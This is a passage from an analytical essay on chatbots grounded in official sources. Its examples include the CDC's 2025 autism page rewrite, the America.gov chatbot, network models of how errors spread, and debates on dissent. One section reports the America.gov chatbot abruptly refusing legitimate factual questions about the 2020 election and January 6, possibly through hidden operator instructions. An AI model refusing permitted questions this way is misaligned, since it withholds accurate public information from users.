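The new text concedes that official reviews found no association between the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism, and that they rated the evidence as strong, but it then criticises the underlying studies. It also quotes reviews that found too little evidence to judge whether the vaccines given in a baby's first year cause autism. In 2012, for example, the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, called the evidence on the diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccines "inadequate to accept or reject" a causal link.

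The reviews did reach those conclusions about particular vaccines, but a shortage of studies on one vaccine is no reason to think it causes autism. The new text also requires studies to have "ruled out the possibility" of a link. No study can do that for any product, because even a very large study can only show that any effect is too small to detect.

The text also contradicts itself. It claims that no studies support the view that the infant vaccines do not cause autism, but later cites a large Danish study that found no increased risk of neurodevelopmental disorders from vaccines containing aluminium, which include several infant vaccines. It singles out one result from that study's supplement, a 67% higher risk of Asperger's syndrome per milligram of aluminium among children born between 2007 and 2018. A study that compares many conditions in many groups will usually produce a few such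 results by chance.

The broader evidence is against a link between vaccines and autism. The American Academy of Pediatrics, quoted by the Autistic Self Advocacy Network (2025), counted more than 40 high-quality studies since 1998, involving over 5.6 million people in seven countries, and concluded that there is no link. Kennedy's department promised a new assessment of the causes of autism. Nine months later, *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* (Seitz and Armour, 2026) reported that his research had not yet produced evidence of a link. By then his department was carrying out a presidential order to change childhood vaccinations.

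### Requests for correction

The CDC justified the edit by citing the Data Quality Act, which requires federal agencies to ensure the quality of the information they publish and allows members of the public to request corrections. Larson (2025), who has a doctorate in pharmacology and toxicology, sent the CDC such a request on 23 November, four days after the edit. She asked the agency to remove the page and demanded a reply to each of her 24 points.

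Some of Larson's best points concern the page's figures. The page reports that about half of surveyed parents of autistic children believed vaccines played a role. Larson traced this to a survey answered by 77 of 150 parents, so "half" meant about 42 people. The page also cites a study that found three times the risk of autism after early hepatitis B vaccination. Larson said the study included only 33 children with autism, nine of them vaccinated. According to the page, official reviewers did find this evidence insufficient.

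Larson's other points are weaker. She objected that the 67% figure does not appear in a particular chart, but the page attributes it to a different chart. She also wrote, incorrectly, that "mitochondrial disorders" is not a medical term. An agency that wanted to dismiss her request could focus on these mistakes, although they don't affect her main argument.

The CDC aims to answer such requests within 60 days. In May 2026 the CDC (2026) told another person, who had also written on 23 November, that his request was still under review after almost six months and that he could expect a reply by 15 July. The letter does not identify the information he had challenged. The CDC (2026) took even longer with requests sent in October and November 2024 about other guidance, which it answered in April 2026. It blamed the delay on administrative changes and told the sender that his requests no longer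 applied because it had since changed the guidance.

The National Foundation for Infectious Diseases (2025), a non-governmental organisation, led a joint letter to the Senate health committee a week after the edit. The epidemiologist Jetelina advised the public to avoid the CDC's website, especially its vaccine material, but said its flu and wastewater data were still good.

In September 2026, CDC's *Autism and Vaccines* still had the new wording and the figures from the parents' survey and the hepatitis B study. Its footnote no longer mentioned the agreement with the Senate chair and said only that scientists have not identified the root causes of autism and that the department would update the page as evidence appeared. By then, the error had been on the page for about ten months.

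### What the edit means for a grounded system

A system that answers from the CDC's website can give a wrong answer here even if its software works correctly. A system that picked up each new version of a page immediately, as GOV.UK Chat does, would have spread the new error as quickly as a correction. One that had not updated since October 2025 would have given the better answer. Software that prioritises recent documents would also have prioritised the false version.

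Because the original heading remains on the page, a system that stores each passage with its heading could give a model "Vaccines do not cause Autism*" followed by a paragraph denying that the statement is evidence-based. The model could then cite the same passage for either answer.

Jetelina's advice is also hard to turn into an approved list. She trusted some of the CDC's data and rejected its pages on vaccines, but a list that approves whole websites has to include or exclude both. A curator could block individual pages but would have to notice each change. Adding the American Academy of Pediatrics to the list would give the model a source that disagrees with the CDC, but no rule for deciding between them.

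Nobody appears to have published a comparison of AI assistants' answers about vaccines and autism from before and after the edit. *CHIBE tested ChatGPT on measles vaccine questions* (Ross, 2026) describes a later University of Pennsylvania test of whether ChatGPT would give evidence-based answers or support vaccine scepticism. Its report came out in October 2026, nearly 11 months after the edit. Because the test collected answers only after the edit, it can't show what the edit changed.

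Laboratory tests suggest the effect would depend on the type of system. Models tend to reject notorious falsehoods more readily than plausible ones, and their training data includes many rebuttals of this claim. A general assistant that searches widely might therefore resist the new wording, but a system that must answer only from federal health pages is less able to.

### America.gov and its health answers

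On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump launched America.gov, a website with a chatbot advertised as giving "simple answers only from official government sources". *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (Legum, 2026) reported that Joe Gebbia, a co-founder of Airbnb, led the site's development. The chatbot uses Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok models. According to *The US government now has an AI chatbot* (Oberoi, 2026), it draws on more than 29,000 official sources to answer questions about benefits, forms, fees, deadlines and eligibility.

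America.gov only provides information for now. At its launch, Trump signed an executive order requiring agencies to integrate many of their services with it, according to *White House launches AI-powered ‘America.gov’ digital front door* (Robles, 2026). People should be able to use it for forms, applications and renewals from early 2027, so its mistakes could then affect what they apply for as well as what they believe.

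Céline Gounder, an infectious disease specialist and medical correspondent for CBS News, tested the chatbot with 37 questions on autism, vaccines and other health subjects. She published the results a day after the launch, in *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* (Gounder, 2026). The chatbot got some things right and others wrong. Gounder noted that its health answers cite agencies that Kennedy runs, including the CDC.

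A set of 37 questions from one doctor can reveal particular faults but not how often ordinary users get wrong answers. For health, the origin of the sources matters more than their number. Hundreds of the 29,000 sources may be health pages, but many of them belong to agencies under one cabinet secretary, Kennedy. On the day of the launch, he told a conference that AI could give patients "a second opinion" better informed than any doctor in the country. But a chatbot limited to his department's pages would repeat the department's views, not offer an independent opinion.

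### Answers that contradicted the president

On other subjects, the chatbot contradicted President Trump, who had just unveiled it. *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (Weissert, 2026) reports its answers to questions the Associated Press asked on launch day. Trump has repeatedly claimed that fraud cost him the 2020 election, but the chatbot answered that official federal sources do not show widespread fraud that changed the outcome. It cited the constitutional amendment that bars anyone from being elected president more than twice, although Trump has often talked about a third term. It also attributed recent warming largely to greenhouse gases from human activity, citing federal science pages, whereas Trump has called climate change a hoax.

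The chatbot also confirmed that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii, which Trump spent years questioning. It said that inflation under Joe Biden was not the worst ever and cited the official consumer price index, according to The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). Democratic senator Adam Schiff posted its answer on the 2020 election, calling it a rare "straight answer" from the administration. An early analysis by the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas found that the chatbot's answers generally relied on evidence from government records, even when those records contradicted Trump.

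The refusals began while Trump was still speaking at the launch. When asked again about the 2020 election, the chatbot replied that it could not answer "political questions", and it gave the same reply about Trump's impeachments and criminal convictions.

The next morning the results varied from user to user. In *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, Lotz (2026) reports that she asked who had won the 2020 election at about 9:15 and got a refusal. A colleague in New Jersey also got refusals, while another in Arkansas got the answer that Biden had won. The chatbot also declined a question about what official documents say about the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, though grounded systems are meant to answer such questions. By the time Lotz's article appeared that afternoon, she was getting answers to these questions again.

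### Why the refusals happened

The cause was not established. The headline on Weissert's report credits the White House with making the chatbot stop, and Legum called it censorship, but neither Weissert nor Legum had evidence of who had changed what. Experts gave Lotz several innocent explanations. A language model's output is partly random, so a question on the border of being too political may be answered on one attempt and refused on the next. Gemini and Grok may also respond differently to the same question.

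The website also stores some answers for up to two hours and reuses them. This could explain why two people got different replies at the same moment, but not why the refusals began, since the chatbot had to produce a refusal before the website could store it. A change to the hidden instructions would explain why they began suddenly. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads an organisation that evaluates AI systems, told Lotz that the results could be due to chance, but that the restrictions might also be steering answers toward what the president or his party wants.

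Only the operators could show whether anyone intervened, by publishing the chatbot's instructions and the times of any changes. The General Services Administration did not immediately answer Lotz's questions about the chatbot's restrictions, and the chatbot did not reveal its instructions when asked. In its statement, the White House neither confirmed nor denied that anyone had intervened, and said that it would keep updating the website to provide "the most accurate and reliable" federal information.

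### One curator or many

Kennedy controlled the department that published the CDC's official position on autism, and he needed to change only one page to alter it. Trump had no equivalent page for inflation. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has published its price index for decades, and banks, unions and newspapers hold copies, so economists would quickly notice a false figure. A chatbot's approved sources can therefore contradict the people in power, even those who own the chatbot, if the sources include several agencies with their own records and professional standards.

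This protection can weaken. In August 2025 Trump dismissed the bureau's commissioner after a poor jobs report. The bureau continued to publish figures that contradicted him, but a president who can replace the heads of statistical agencies may eventually influence what they publish. The protection also covers only subjects on which more than one office keeps records, and federal vaccine advice comes mostly from Kennedy's department.

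Some of the contradictions may have a mundane explanation. The chatbot called the Pentagon the headquarters of the Department of Defense, although Trump had signed an order a year earlier to rebrand the department as the Department of War. The chatbot may have been following the department's legal name, or it may have found outdated pages. The climate pages may also be outdated. If so, the contradictions on those subjects would end once someone edited the pages.

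An operator who dislikes what the sources contain can also tell the chatbot to refuse to answer. A refusal does less damage than a false answer with an official link, because the user knows to look elsewhere and the records remain available. Journalists noticed the refusals on America.gov within hours, partly because they knew what the answer should be. They would be slower to notice if the operator quietly removed a few documents from a collection of 29,000, because the chatbot would still answer from the rest.

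### Who chooses the sources in other products

The CDC case shows why it matters who selects a product's sources, whether users can inspect the selection, and where they can report an error. OpenEvidence, the search tool for doctors, has licensing agreements with medical publishers, including those of the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA*. The company decides what the tool searches, but the journals control what they publish. Each answer lists its references, so a doctor can check them, but the list doesn't show everything the tool could have searched. A doctor can report a bad answer to the company, but if the fault is in a paper, only the journal can correct or retract it. The tool then has to detect the notice, which it did badly in the 2025 test of retracted papers.

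GOV.UK Chat is easier to inspect. Government departments write the pages, and the Government Digital Service decides which types of page to include and has explained publicly how it does so. All the sources are on a public website. A user who follows a citation to a faulty page can report the problem through a link at the bottom, and the report goes to the government, which publishes both the page and the chatbot. Getting an answer to a complaint can still take a long time, as the CDC's correspondence shows.

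Truth Social, the social network owned by Donald Trump's company Trump Media, introduced a search tool called Truth Search AI in August 2025. The AI company Perplexity supplies the technology and lets its business customers restrict which websites the search covers. Axios reporters who tried the tool that month found that it relied heavily on conservative outlets, especially Fox News. Each answer cites its sources, but the citations do not show which websites Trump Media has excluded. Trump Media promised to refine the tool based on user feedback. That might improve the search, but news outlets would still have to correct any errors in their own articles.

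## Whether grounded systems suppress the dissent that exposes errors

Publishers usually correct an approved text only after somebody shows that it is wrong. Dissent here means a reasoned challenge to the text, backed by evidence. A grounded system could make these challenges harder to hear, but it could also make errors easier to find.

### Mill's argument for hearing critics

In chapter 2 of *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that nobody may silence an opinion, even if only one person in the world holds it. Everyone else loses the chance to correct an error if the opinion is true, or the clearer understanding that comes from defending the truth against it if it is false. He wrote that people who suppress a view because they are sure it is false treat their own certainty as if it were absolute.

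Mill argued that we can reasonably act on a belief only because other people have been free to attack it and have failed. He was answering the objection that governments already levy taxes and fight wars on fallible judgement, so they may also ban opinions they consider false and dangerous. In his view, a government that bans such attacks removes its own grounds for confidence, because even our best-supported beliefs have no safeguard except "a standing invitation to the whole world to prove them unfounded".

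A chatbot that answers only from official pages can keep criticism from its users without coercing anyone. Critics can still publish, and users can look elsewhere. Mill was writing about coercion, but he also held that human judgement deserves trust only while the means of correcting it are "kept constantly at hand", and that facts and arguments have no effect on people until someone presents them. By that standard, criticism can be legally published and still be useless to people who rely on the chatbot, because they never see it.

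### When shared evidence misleads a whole group

Mill thought that people come closer to the truth by hearing everything that can be said about a subject. Kevin Zollman, in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), used a mathematical model to show that sharing information can make a group less reliable.

In his example, four medical researchers choose between an old treatment, whose success rate they know, and a new one that may be better or worse. Using the old treatment teaches them nothing about the new one. At the start, researchers A, B, C and D put the probability that the new treatment is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each uses the treatment she thinks is better, so only C and D try the new one.

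Suppose the new treatment really is better, but C and D both get disappointing results. Such a result has a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. The researchers share their results and revise their estimates with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. For D, the most optimistic of them, this gives

P(new is better) = (0.66 × 0.4²) / (0.66 × 0.4² + 0.34 × 0.6²) = 0.46

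D now prefers the old treatment too. The other three estimates fall to between 0.18 and 0.32. Nobody tries the new treatment again, so the group gets no more evidence about it and never finds out that it was better. The chance of two bad results in a row is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If D had seen only her own result, her estimate would have been about 0.56. She would have continued, and her next results might have exposed the mistake.

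Economists call this a bandit problem. Zollman simulated small groups of researchers in three arrangements and ran each simulation 10,000 times. In the ring, each researcher sees only the results of two neighbours. The wheel adds one researcher whose results everyone sees, and in the complete network everyone sees all the results. The ring settled on the better treatment most often and the complete network least often, but the complete network settled much faster.

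A grounded system resembles the member at the centre of the wheel. Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal, the economists who built the original model, called such members a "royal family". They proved that, under mild assumptions, an infinitely long line of researchers is certain to find the better option. They also proved that adding a royal family removes this certainty, because its bad luck can mislead everyone at once. In Zollman's small groups, however, the total number of connections mattered more than whether the group had a central member.

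### How narrow the effect is

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran Zollman's simulations with other values. Zollman had given the old method a success rate of 50% and the new one 50.1%. With ten researchers who each made 1,000 trials a round, the ring's advantage shrank to less than two percentage points when the new method succeeded 51% of the time, and it vanished at 52.5%. Larger groups also gained little from the ring. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the complete network found the better method in 99.12% of runs and the ring in 100%. The ring took an average of 1,977 rounds, compared with 20 for the complete network.

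Sharing less evidence therefore helps only when a small group, scarce data or nearly equal options make the problem hard. Even then, Rosenstock and colleagues think it is better to have some researchers keep testing the unpopular option, or to have the group demand more data before it settles on an answer, than to withhold evidence.

Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, agrees that variety of opinion matters only for difficult problems. He cites several laboratory experiments in which limiting what people could see sometimes improved a group's search. But he also notes that preserving variety delays agreement, and that some ways of doing it tend to split a community into hostile camps. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, also warn of the harm done when scientists are slow to agree on a successful theory.

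Medicine often falls in the difficult range. In the POISE trial of beta-blockers before surgery, the death rates differed by less than one percentage point, and detecting that difference took thousands of patients. But a randomised trial assigns comparable patients to both treatments whatever their doctors believe. The researchers in Zollman's model never do this. A field that keeps running such trials has some protection even if every doctor consults the same source.

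The model also differs from a grounded system in that Zollman's researchers see each other's results, whereas someone who asks a chatbot usually gets a conclusion. Zollman's review describes a simpler model that is closer to the chatbot case. A bag holds mostly red or mostly blue marbles. People draw three each in private and announce in turn which colour they think is more common. Suppose you draw two blue and one red, but the person before you has said "red". That person must have drawn at least two reds, so your combined draws are either tied or favour red, and you say "red" as well. Those after you reason the same way, so the whole group can be wrong even when everyone's combined draws point to the right answer. Groups in laboratory experiments mostly behave as this model predicts. An answer that gives the trial results behind a recommendation is therefore safer than one that gives only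 the recommendation, because the reader can weigh the evidence again.

### Dissent that harms inquiry

Most philosophers of science value dissent, but Biddle and Leuschner (2015), in *Climate Skepticism and the Manufacture of Doubt*, argue that some of it slows the growth of knowledge. They propose four conditions that are together enough to make dissent harmful:

- Wrongly rejecting the accepted hypothesis would probably have severe consequences outside science.
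- The dissenting research breaks established standards.
- It avoids risks to producers at the public's expense.
- The two kinds of risk fall largely on different people.

Research on bisphenol A, an industrial chemical that resembles the hormone oestrogen, illustrates what "breaking a standard" means. About 90% of government-funded studies of low doses found a link with ill health, but no industry-funded study did. Some of the industry studies used a strain of rat unusually insensitive to oestrogen.

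Part of the harm is the time scientists spend responding. After two critics published flawed attacks on a graph of past temperatures by the climate scientist Michael Mann, a congressman demanded Mann's funding sources, computer code and research history. Mann called the reply "a major time sink". Biddle and Leuschner also cite evidence that climate reports have underestimated emissions and sea-level rise. They suggest that fear of such attacks may be one reason, but admit that link is hard to establish.

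The conditions miss some clear cases. Miller, in *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?*, reports an objection by Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann that people who deny that HIV causes AIDS, or who attack childhood vaccines, work against drug companies' interests. Le Bihan and Amadi (2016), in *Epistemically Detrimental Dissent*, argue that severe consequences and outside agendas enable the harm but do not define it.

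Miller instead considers dissent inappropriate if it comes from a politically illegitimate process, spreads the risks of error unfairly, or uses a standard of evidence outside the workable range. To illustrate a bad standard, he describes an industry researcher who found that nearly all ladybirds fed a modified corn had died after eight days. In the next experiment, the researcher stopped recording after seven days and judged the corn safe.

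The CDC's rewritten page on autism fails the last part of Miller's test because no study could meet its standard of proof. Here the harmful dissent was on the official page, and the critics were defending the older scientific view. A list of approved sources can keep out bad arguments only while its curators reject them.

### How grounding can hinder or help a critic

The most direct way for a grounded system to suppress dissent is to leave critics' work off its list of approved sources. A system limited to European heart guidelines in 2010 would have recommended beta-blockers before high-risk surgery and could have left out the deaths in the POISE trial. Specialists could still have read the trial in a journal, but patients and ordinary doctors would have lost information that might have led them to question the advice sooner and press the society that issued the guidelines to change it.

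A grounded system can also leave out criticism that its approved sources contain. Software searching WHO's technical brief of March 2020 could easily have retrieved the passage on droplets but not the later one on other agencies' airborne precautions. The omission would not have been deliberate, and an outsider could not have detected it by inspecting the list of sources.

A reader who opens a whole page may notice that it contradicts itself or their own experience, but a two-sentence answer offers fewer clues. Some users in the early GOV.UK trial trusted the brand too much. If such users also stop opening the pages, the publisher loses error reports it would otherwise have received.

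Citations make it easier to challenge errors, because they lead doubtful readers to the cited page and to someone who can change it. Even if the model did not actually use that page, the link lets readers check it.

Corrections also spread better through a grounded system than by word of mouth. Zollman's review describes a model by LaCroix, Geil and O'Connor (2021) in which anyone can pick up a false idea, but only people who have picked it up take in the correction and pass it on, so the correction spreads less widely than the error. When a publisher corrects a page that a grounded system uses, every answer from then on can reflect the correction. People who asked earlier still have the old answer, unless the operator has a record of who asked and contacts them.

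A list of approved sources that includes several independent bodies contains some dissent, as when America.gov's federal sources contradicted the president. Readers lose that protection if the software picks one body's page and does not mention the others.

### What happens to the lag if readers stop reporting

The formula for the standing error share can put a size on the danger. Suppose that every correction starts with a reader's report, that a share *g* of readers rely on a grounded system, and that those readers never report anything. Reports arrive at only 1 − *g* of the former rate, so the average error lasts L/(1 − g) years instead of *L*, and the share of wrong statements becomes

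w = hL/(1 − g + hL)

If 5% of correct statements become wrong each year and errors last three years without the system, 13% of statements are wrong. With the system, that share rises to 23% at *g* = 0.5 and 43% at *g* = 0.8. The increase accelerates because errors last twice as long each time the number of remaining reporters halves.

But many corrections start elsewhere, with new trials, lawsuits or specialists working from original evidence. If only a share *c* of corrections depends on readers, the lag becomes L/(1 − cg), and the danger shrinks quickly:

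| Share of readers relying on the system | All corrections start with readers | Half do | A fifth do |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| 50% | 23% | 17% | 14% |
| 80% | 43% | 20% | 15% |

Well-known corrections suggest that *c* is low for serious errors. Specialists or new trials exposed the errors about babies' sleep, peanuts and airborne spread, and judges restored the missing banking law. But these cases are a skewed sample, because the errors that become famous are the ones that needed an expert, while ordinary readers fix many small mistakes that no historian records.

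Readers and experts are also harder to separate than the formula implies. Timothy Messer-Kruse went to the Haymarket trial records because of a student's question. The team that counted 46 chromosomes in liver cells gave up because it trusted the accepted number. A specialist who defers to the source won't correct it, so heavy use of a grounded tool by doctors could matter more than heavy use by the public.

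Users of the system may report errors too. If they do so *k* times as often as people who read the pages directly, and all corrections start with readers, the lag is L/(1 − g(1 − k)). At *k* = 1 the system does not change the lag. If clear links and a reporting button raised *k* to 1.5, at *g* = 0.8 the lag would fall from three years to about 2.1 and the error share to just under 10%. The design of a feedback form can therefore determine whether grounding lengthens or shortens the life of an error.

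### Studies of lock-in

There is little direct evidence. The most developed study of AI and lock-in, *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025), is about a loop in which models learn from people who have learned from models. In its mathematical model, one AI adviser and *N* − 1 people estimate the same unknown number, each taking their own noisy measurements. The people also learn the adviser's estimate, and the adviser learns theirs. The people treat the adviser's estimate as independent evidence, although it is partly based on their own earlier estimates, so they count those estimates twice.

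Let λ₁ be the weight that the adviser gives each person's view and λ₂ the weight that each person gives the adviser's. Qiu and colleagues proved that the group never settles on the true value if

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

At or below 1, it does settle there. With 100 people, weights slightly above 0.1 are enough to cause the failure. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that real people probably give each voice less weight as a crowd grows, so a large population does not automatically meet the condition.

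They also ran a simulation in which GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, played both 100 people and an authority that summarised the group's opinions and reported them back. On each of four contested subjects, such as whether population decline benefits the young, the group's views ended up clustered near one extreme. Language models may change their stated opinions more easily than people do, so the simulation shows that the loop can occur but not how strong it is among real people.

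Qiu and colleagues' third piece of evidence comes from 837,989 real conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over about a year. They measured the variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion in the users' messages. This variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The trend turned downward at each of the three model updates they could examine. A separate analysis of the most active 1% of users gave results in the same direction on all six measures, but only two were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues do not know what caused the drops and call the evidence preliminary.

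None of this involved an approved list, and the mathematics gives a reason to expect a different result with one. If users' opinions don't affect an official page, λ₁ = 0 and this loop cannot start. But the proof also assumes that the adviser keeps taking measurements. A neglected page isn't updated with new measurements, so it can preserve an error without any loop. The loop could return if officials began drafting their pages with chatbots that had learned from the public.

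### Studies of knowledge collapse and narrowing

Andrew Peterson's theory of knowledge collapse concerns the variety of information more than its accuracy. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) quotes his definition, a "progressive narrowing over time" of the information available to people, and adds that chatbots and search summaries are becoming easier to use than alternatives such as libraries. If people stop consulting rare sources that contradict the standard account, collapse would also slow the correction of errors. This is plausible, but Peterson's argument is theoretical, and he does not test a grounded system.

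*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) examines a related model in which AI replaces human effort but does not replenish the shared knowledge that this effort used to produce. The paper accepts that the risk is real but finds that the model's central result depends on how much people reduce their own effort as AI improves, which nobody had measured for the model. The model also assumes that AI cannot create general knowledge, which is increasingly hard to defend.

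In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), Hao and colleagues compared natural scientists who used AI with those who did not, across three periods from early machine learning to language models. On average, the AI users published 3.02 times as many papers, received 4.84 times as many citations and became team leaders 1.37 years earlier. But AI adoption was associated with a smaller range of topics across science as a whole, which *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) also notes. When a field crowds into subjects with plentiful data, fewer people look where an accepted answer might be wrong. Hao and colleagues say they cannot fully establish cause and effect, and ambitious scientists may adopt new tools sooner. Much of the AI in their study analysed data rather than answering questions from documents, so the findings apply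 to grounded systems only by analogy.

*RAG Collapse* (2026) comes closest to the question because it tests retrieval. It found that a model's responses collapse when it retrieves its own earlier answers. Approved lists should help because they exclude most machine-written web pages. But *RAG Collapse* points out that a person can write an article by hand and still take its substance from a chatbot, which no AI detector would flag. An official who does that could put a model's mistake into an approved source that the same model later cites.

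Another recent simulation suggests that the ability to override an AI might protect users. In the 1980s, the anthropologist Alan Rogers showed a paradox: copying others takes each person little effort but need not make a population better off, because copiers depend on the people who still check things for themselves. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) reports that Collins and colleagues (2026) added an AI system that tracked the population's average belief, and the paradox remained. It disappeared when people could override the AI by learning for themselves after a copied answer had failed.

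That remedy requires people to notice the failure. Someone who pays the wrong fee for a form soon finds out. A parent in the 1970s who put a baby to sleep on its front, as advised, almost always had a healthy baby, and only a comparison of many families could reveal the risk. User reports are therefore likely to catch practical errors but miss those that show up only across many cases, however carefully an operator designs the feedback form.

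### Ways to keep disagreement visible

Courts print dissents beside the rulings they dispute. A grounded system could likewise store a labelled minority view in the same passage as the statement it challenges, so that a search returns both. Mill admired the Catholic Church's similar practice of hearing a "devil's advocate" before declaring anyone a saint. If the European advice on beta-blockers had carried such a note in 2010, doctors reading it could have learned about the deaths in the POISE trial.

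The hard part is choosing which objections to include. If curators include every objection, a page on vaccines will make the evidence look evenly divided. Miller's test offers some help, because a curator can ask what evidence would change the objector's mind and leave out anyone who demands the impossible. Curators should also find it easy to accept objections they can check in minutes, such as the claim that witnesses testified at the Haymarket trial.

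Showing conflicts between listed sources takes less judgement, since the curator has already accepted all of them. A user in March 2020 could have learned that the WHO and the American and European agencies disagreed about precautions. The software would have to distinguish a current disagreement from an old page that contradicts its replacement, which again requires end dates. Showing conflicts also wouldn't have exposed the mistaken count of 48 human chromosomes, because the standard works all agreed on it.

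Reporting channels can deal with an error that all the listed sources share if somebody outside the list knows better. Their weakness is slow replies, as people who wrote to the CDC found. An operator could publish each report with its date and the reply, so that later critics could build on it and outsiders could measure the delay. Once a report passed a first check, the disputed passage could carry a notice. The European heart society could have added one to its advice on beta-blockers in November 2011.

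Open reporting channels also attract campaigns of the kind that Biddle and Leuschner describe. Requiring evidence with each report and answering duplicates together would reduce the burden, but a determined group could still occupy a small team for months. Still, reporting channels mostly take up staff time, while labelled minority views are more likely to mislead users. On contested subjects with wealthy interests on one side, the loss of staff time is easier to accept.

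### Models that disagree with official bodies

A bolder design would let the model contradict an approved source. Developers have published general rules that bear on this. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe the character that Anthropic wants its model Claude to have, and the document's content "directly shapes Claude's behavior". They argue in the section on honesty, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, that people "need to be able to trust what AIs like Claude are telling us". Their standards include being truthful and calibrated. A calibrated speaker expresses as much confidence as the evidence supports, so a calibrated model that knew about POISE could not repeat the 2009 guideline as settled fact.

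OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, puts more emphasis on who gives the instructions. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Spec's core, the Chain of Command, as a way of "deciding which instructions should apply" when those from OpenAI, product developers and users conflict. OpenAI's summary of an earlier version includes a section called "Seek the truth together", but also states that users and developers can override most of the guidelines. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists "Assume an objective point of view" among that version's user-level rules, which rank below a developer's instructions. If a developer told the model to answer only from approved pages, it would therefore usually do so, even if it would have answered differently by default.

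The main objection to a freer model is that its judgement is another authority, and a less accountable one than the curator it overrules. A health department has a minister, a legislature can question its officials, and the public can send it complaints. Outsiders cannot inspect the training that produced a model's opinion, and the opinion may change with the wording of the question. Publishing the model's rules helps only partly, since Anthropic warns that Claude's outputs "might not always adhere to the constitution's ideals". *Narrowing the Horizon* argues that reliance on a few models already moves power over public knowledge to a few institutions, many of them private. Letting models overrule official sources would add to that power.

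A defender can reply that official bodies are often unaccountable in practice; the CDC, for example, has left people waiting for answers. A model also has no past statement to protect, whereas embarrassment may have slowed WHO's change of position on airborne spread. These are fair points, but they matter only if the model's judgement is good enough. Under the accuracy formula, when most sources are sound, wrongly overruling even a few of them can cancel the benefit of correcting many unsound ones.

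That calculation assumes that the model's view replaces the official answer. The model could instead give the official answer in full and state its doubt separately, with the evidence, so that a mistaken doubt would do less damage. Or the operator could keep the doubts away from users by regularly running the model over the approved pages and sending any suspected errors to the staff who maintain them. A false alarm would then take up some staff time without misleading users, but the number of false alarms would still matter. The small Llama model that mislabelled current medical advice as superseded would have wrongly flagged almost half of the sound recommendations it checked.
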